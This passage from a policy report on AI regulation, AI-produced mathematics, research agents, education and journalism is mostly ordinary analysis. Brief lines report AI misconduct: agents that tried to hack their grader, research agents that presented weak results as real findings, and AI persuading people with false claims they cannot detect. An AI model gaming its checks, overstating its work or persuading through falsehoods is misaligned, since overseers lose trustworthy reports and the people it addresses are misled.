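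A politician could use the power to block a model to punish one company or help another. Amodei would confine the power to the four risks and add protection against favouritism, and Anthropic's draft would require a judge's consent. The worry is realistic. In November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a security scandal, the company's directors brought him back under pressure from President Trump and Vice President Vance. Lau and colleagues also report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling, and that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department.

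But the government already influences releases. Hashim and his colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licences as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. If officials can pressure companies informally, a law with published criteria and a right of appeal could limit abuse, though it could also enable it. Review by a judge is the most important safeguard here, but an emergency order would need to take effect first, with a hearing within days.

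Large developers might also shape the rules to suit themselves. Le Pogam fears requirements that only they can afford, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn similar accusations. Anthropic's framework would exempt a start-up that earned $20 million and spent $100 million on research, which rebuts much of the accusation. Hashim thinks the draft is too weak, which serves Anthropic's business, and that passing it could prevent stronger laws. This criticism is harder to rebut, because weak rules would protect large developers from stricter ones without keeping competitors out.

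Governments also need people who can apply the rules. If the government placed six evaluators, as many as METR has had at Anthropic, in each of five companies, it would need 30 people who understood frontier training. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, and AI companies offer such people far more. Private evaluation organizations can pay better, but they may depend on the companies for their income. Congress could allow higher salaries for this work and charge developers to cover them. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, from an institute that campaigns for compulsory audits, warns that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. The number of people needed may therefore rise.

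Legislation may arrive too late. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) adds that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

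Wiblin thinks some measures could still pass by very large margins. He expects both parties to support stronger export controls and protection of model weights, and perhaps mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and emergency shutdown powers. Congress can also attach provisions to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the defence budget. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that leading House Democrats have already asked five developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, though the companies can refuse until the law changes.

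Apart from its emergency powers, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after becoming law. If it became law in March 2027, those provisions would begin in September 2028, by which time Amodei thinks powerful AI will probably exist. California's SB 53 came into force about three months after the governor signed it, but a company needs much less preparation to publish a safety plan than a government needs to set up a federal testing service. Congress could shorten the wait by giving CAISI money to recruit evaluators before the standards they will apply are settled.

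## What should universities and news media prepare?

People who oppose a halt direct most of their advice to governments and AI companies, and much less to universities and newspapers. Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research on AI's risks and name the free press among the democratic institutions that AI weakens. Buterin proposes ways to fight false information. Most of the detailed advice for universities and newspapers comes from mathematicians, education regulators and press groups, who generally take no position on a halt.

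Several of the other plans depend on universities and news media. If-then commitments need people outside the companies who can tell whether a test is any good, and voters can't judge how fast AI should advance if they don't know what it can do.

### Safety research outside the companies

Universities can't afford to train a frontier model, but a lot of safety research doesn't require one. Researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer, which is a benefit of open release to weigh against its dangers. For larger experiments, they need computing power from outside the university. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource has given researchers access to computing power, data and models since its pilot began in January 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, for grants of up to £1 million each.

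Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the American pilot, and Anthropic also backs the British project. OpenAI offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This helps them do research with AI, but it doesn't let them inspect a model in training. The model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was never a product. To inspect such models, university testers would need access like METR's at Anthropic.

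Researchers and journalists who test AI models also need protection from the companies that make them. In 2024, a group of academics that included Narayanan and Kapoor asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. Without such a promise, a company can close the account of anyone who finds something embarrassing.

Amodei wants better statistics on jobs, and university economists could analyse them without a stake in the result. Law schools could work out which agreements to slow down are legal under competition law, and who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer. Universities should also know what an AI company may do with unpublished ideas before their staff type them into its chatbot. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports claims that OpenAI used unpublished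 research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools. OpenAI strongly denies any wrongdoing.

### 722 manuscripts

AI can now produce research faster than people can check it. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. At that rate, the published families took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro, not counting failed attempts.

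Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that in October about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. That left about 216 families of results for people to check. If each took two weeks, one expert would need more than eight years.

The day after OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on math problems, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results had been published without full verification. The remaining 719 manuscripts therefore included both machine-checked proofs and claims that a person still needed to check.

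An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and compute, and not to use breakthroughs as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI consulted the group and disclosed the compute and the number of problems tried. But it didn't publish the prompts or the model's name, and the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The number of problems tried is especially useful because without it, readers couldn't tell whether the model solves one problem in ten or nearly all of them.

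Sixteen mathematicians had earlier published the Leiden Declaration, with recommendations for researchers, organisations, governments and companies, as Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports. The declaration states that mathematicians can choose whether and how to use AI and are responsible for keeping the discipline healthy, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics went further and called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott might make the company more careful, but OpenAI would also lose some of the people best able to find its mistakes.

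Lean can't check whether a proof is new or properly credits earlier work. In August, OpenAI announced ten results, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used recent ideas from other mathematicians without citing them properly. Noticing this required people who knew the literature.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

The Riemann Hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but a file might prove an easier statement under a famous name or rely on an extra assumption.

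Volunteers looked for both problems. Two separate tools confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. This was sensible, since OpenAI's agents had tried to hack their grader in July. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof.

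The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly correct, but the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI's September claim about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, also has a Lean certificate, but human mathematicians have not yet checked it with the same confidence, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

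James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, says no person yet fully understands the Riemann proof. Terence Tao, also a Fields Medalist, compared the achievement to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He said mathematicians value hard problems for the ideas people find while solving them, but had learned "almost nothing" from this proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods, so that may change. Universities usually reward the first person to prove a theorem. If machines prove many theorems, departments will also need to reward people who explain and check the proofs, or few young researchers will risk spending years on that work.

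### Research without a proof checker

Most subjects have no proof checker like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Toner and Narayanan, tested agents on questions that no program can grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, whose findings the agents couldn't look up. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

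Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Both agents finished early, with more than half their model budget unspent.

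The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds those reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. AI reviewers might therefore help universities screen out bad papers. But the study included no good papers, so it didn't test whether the reviewers would recognise one.

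Two papers make a small test, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. The rejections are still evidence about the models of mid-2026, but stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The rejections are also consistent with OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days of research work for each day its people do, if much of that work is engineering.

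Ordinary peer review would be a worse test. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If a poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰), and it can advertise that one without mentioning the rest. Conferences could ask companies how many papers they submitted, much as the mathematicians asked OpenAI for the number of problems.

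### Coursework and examinations

Universities can no longer assume that a good essay shows what a student knows. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at the University of Reading submitted take-home psychology exam answers under the names of 33 invented students. The answers were written by GPT-4, which writes much worse than today's models. Markers failed to spot 94 per cent of them and gave them higher grades, on average, than real students got.

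Education bodies mostly advise universities to redesign assessment. The Russell Group of British research universities agreed in 2023 to adapt assessment and to teach students and staff to use AI well. Australia's regulator published similar advice that year. The University of Sydney has gone furthest in separating supervised assessments, which check what students can do alone, from other work, in which they may use AI.

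Supervision takes staff time. A 20-minute oral examination for each of 200 students takes 67 staff hours, or 133 if two examiners attend. A university can reduce the hours by supervising a few important examinations in each degree instead of every assignment.

A ban on AI would leave students unprepared for work, but unlimited use can stop them learning. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey, those who could use a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on maths practice problems than those without one. When the chatbot was taken away for the exam, they did 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The trial covered only a few school lessons, so the figures may not apply to university courses, but they show that students can produce better coursework while learning less.

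The agents' failures in the research study suggest what advanced students still need to practise, such as judging whether a question has really been answered and abandoning an approach that doesn't work. Doctoral students usually learn these skills by struggling with a problem for years. If a model might solve that problem in an afternoon, supervisors will need to choose topics that teach the skills even if somebody else gets the answer first.

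### Checking what companies claim

Reporters have to assess the same large number of claims with less time and usually less expertise. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A reporter could have learned this by emailing Bloom.

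But reflexive doubt would have misled readers in November 2026. Tao had suggested in October that nobody would prove the Riemann Hypothesis before 2050, and Anthropic had said in August that it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. When Alpöge published, Maynard put the chance that the proof was right at 98 to 99 per cent, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). News stories that called the proof "unverified" were accurate for a day, but they left out how confident an expert already was. Common Dreams was still using the word after the certification. Reporters would do better to say who has checked a claim, what they checked and how sure they are, and to update the story when that changes.

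Small errors spread too. Mint reported that Alpöge's work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. International Business Times reports that Alpöge has since apologised for a joke about that figure.

Specialist reporters should make fewer such mistakes. Quanta Magazine has started a regular dispatch on mathematics and AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, pays for reporters to cover AI in ordinary newsrooms. Some of its money comes from donors who worry about AI risk, so newsrooms that host these reporters should tell readers about that funding.

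Both news organisations and researchers can have conflicts of interest over AI. OpenAI pays several publishers for their articles and has funded new local newsrooms for Axios, while The New York Times has been suing it since 2023. Alpöge works for the company whose model he praised, and he published the day after the company's shares began trading. Readers need to know about such conflicts to judge how much independent checking a story or proof needs, though the conflicts don't make it false. The press group Reporters Without Borders recommends in its Paris Charter on AI and Journalism (2023) that news organisations keep their independence in dealings with AI companies and remain answerable for everything they publish, including material made with AI.

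Test scores need particular care, because a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software of ARC Prize, which runs the test. The same day it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing which information stays available to the model.

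Both scores are real, but 62.7% is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while 99.9% shows what it can do with tools designed for it. A headline with only the higher score would suggest that Astra had beaten its rivals under equal conditions, and one with only the lower score would hide what customers might soon be able to do. A headline can include both with little extra length, as in "GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on puzzle test, 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools". The story should add that ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score means Astra is AGI.

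### How persuasive AI has become

AI systems will also argue with readers directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, compared AI with people who are good at changing minds. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

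The human debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
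|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

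The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came in under a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when their partner was making false claims.

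Most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. Participants were also paid to talk to strangers, whereas voters can close the window or ask a friend. The study shows that AI can persuade people in a single conversation, but nobody yet knows what daily conversations over an election campaign would do.

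Audiences can do little to protect themselves from false claims they can't recognise. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI systems will depend largely on the people who build and deploy them. They note that earlier research did not find that labelling a message as AI-generated made it less persuasive. A newspaper can still help by checking popular chatbots' answers about an election and publishing the errors, as it would when fact-checking a politician's speech.

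### Provenance, notes and markets

A provenance standard records where an image or recording came from. The best known is C2PA, whose founders in 2021 included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed the file and signs it cryptographically. If someone later alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. The Paris Charter asks news organisations to make the origin of their material traceable and to clearly distinguish real images from artificial ones.

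The technique is useful to a newspaper that wants to prove its own photographs are real, but it has worked poorly for the public. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. A month earlier Nikon had suspended its own signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that it hadn't taken. A missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake, since most genuine pictures don't have one. The technique also offers no protection against the text-only persuasion described above.

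Buterin recommends crowd-sourced notes and prediction markets as part of his programme for favouring defence over attack. On the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, which makes it hard for one political side to control the system.

In a 2025 study in the journal PNAS, these notes cut a post's reposts by about 46 per cent after they appeared, but by only about 12 per cent over the post's whole life. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the sharing had already happened by the time the note appeared. X never displays most of the notes that people write. X has allowed AI to draft notes since 2025, which could speed up the drafting, but AI also speeds up the production of false posts. Notes also can't reach private conversations with a chatbot.

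In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 30 per cent. Reporters could quote such prices beside a company's own forecast, but traders can manipulate them. In a 2025 experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed bets that randomly shifted prices in 817 markets. The effect had partly faded after 60 days but was still visible. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate.

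Prediction markets are also least helpful on the largest question in this debate, whether AI will kill everyone. A contract that pays $1 if that happens will never pay anybody, so a selfish trader should value it at nothing, however high the risk. Markets can do better on questions that have a clear answer and a near date, such as whether a company will release a model by March.

### Does coverage make AGI inevitable?

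Journalists often write about when AGI will arrive, but seldom about whether it will. Common Dreams reports that Fithian, the Berkeley statistician, thinks public debate has followed the AI companies' lead for too long. But the companies disagree about whether AGI is inevitable, as Wang's remarks showed.

Belief in inevitability could matter most in the coordination game described earlier, where any winner has an even chance of killing everyone. Let *q* be the chance that the rival stops. Under the earlier scoring, a government gets 0.5 + 2.5*q* from stopping and 1 + *q* from continuing, so it does better by stopping if *q* is above one third. If constant talk of an unstoppable race lowers its estimate of *q* from 40 per cent to 30, it should continue, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed.

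The American press has helped create a false race before. In the late 1950s, newspaper columnists such as Joseph Alsop warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap", and by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than feared. The United States expanded its missile force anyway. But Alsop was repeating what some officials and air force officers believed, so newspapers amplified the error more than they caused it.

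Universities and news media probably have little direct influence on whether AGI is developed. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it because they expect to profit, and governments have their own intelligence agencies to inform them. Coverage is more likely to affect what voters think they can ask for, and so what politicians offer.

Newspapers could also make the opposite mistake and avoid forecasts of AGI for fear of encouraging it. Hospitals and schools would then have less reason to prepare, and readers would be badly served if the forecasts came true. A reporter can avoid both mistakes by saying who made a forecast, what they stand to gain and what it assumes. For example, a reporter could write "OpenAI expects to build an automated AI researcher if it can keep expanding its data centres", so that readers can see that the company is making a choice and that others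 might be able to influence it.
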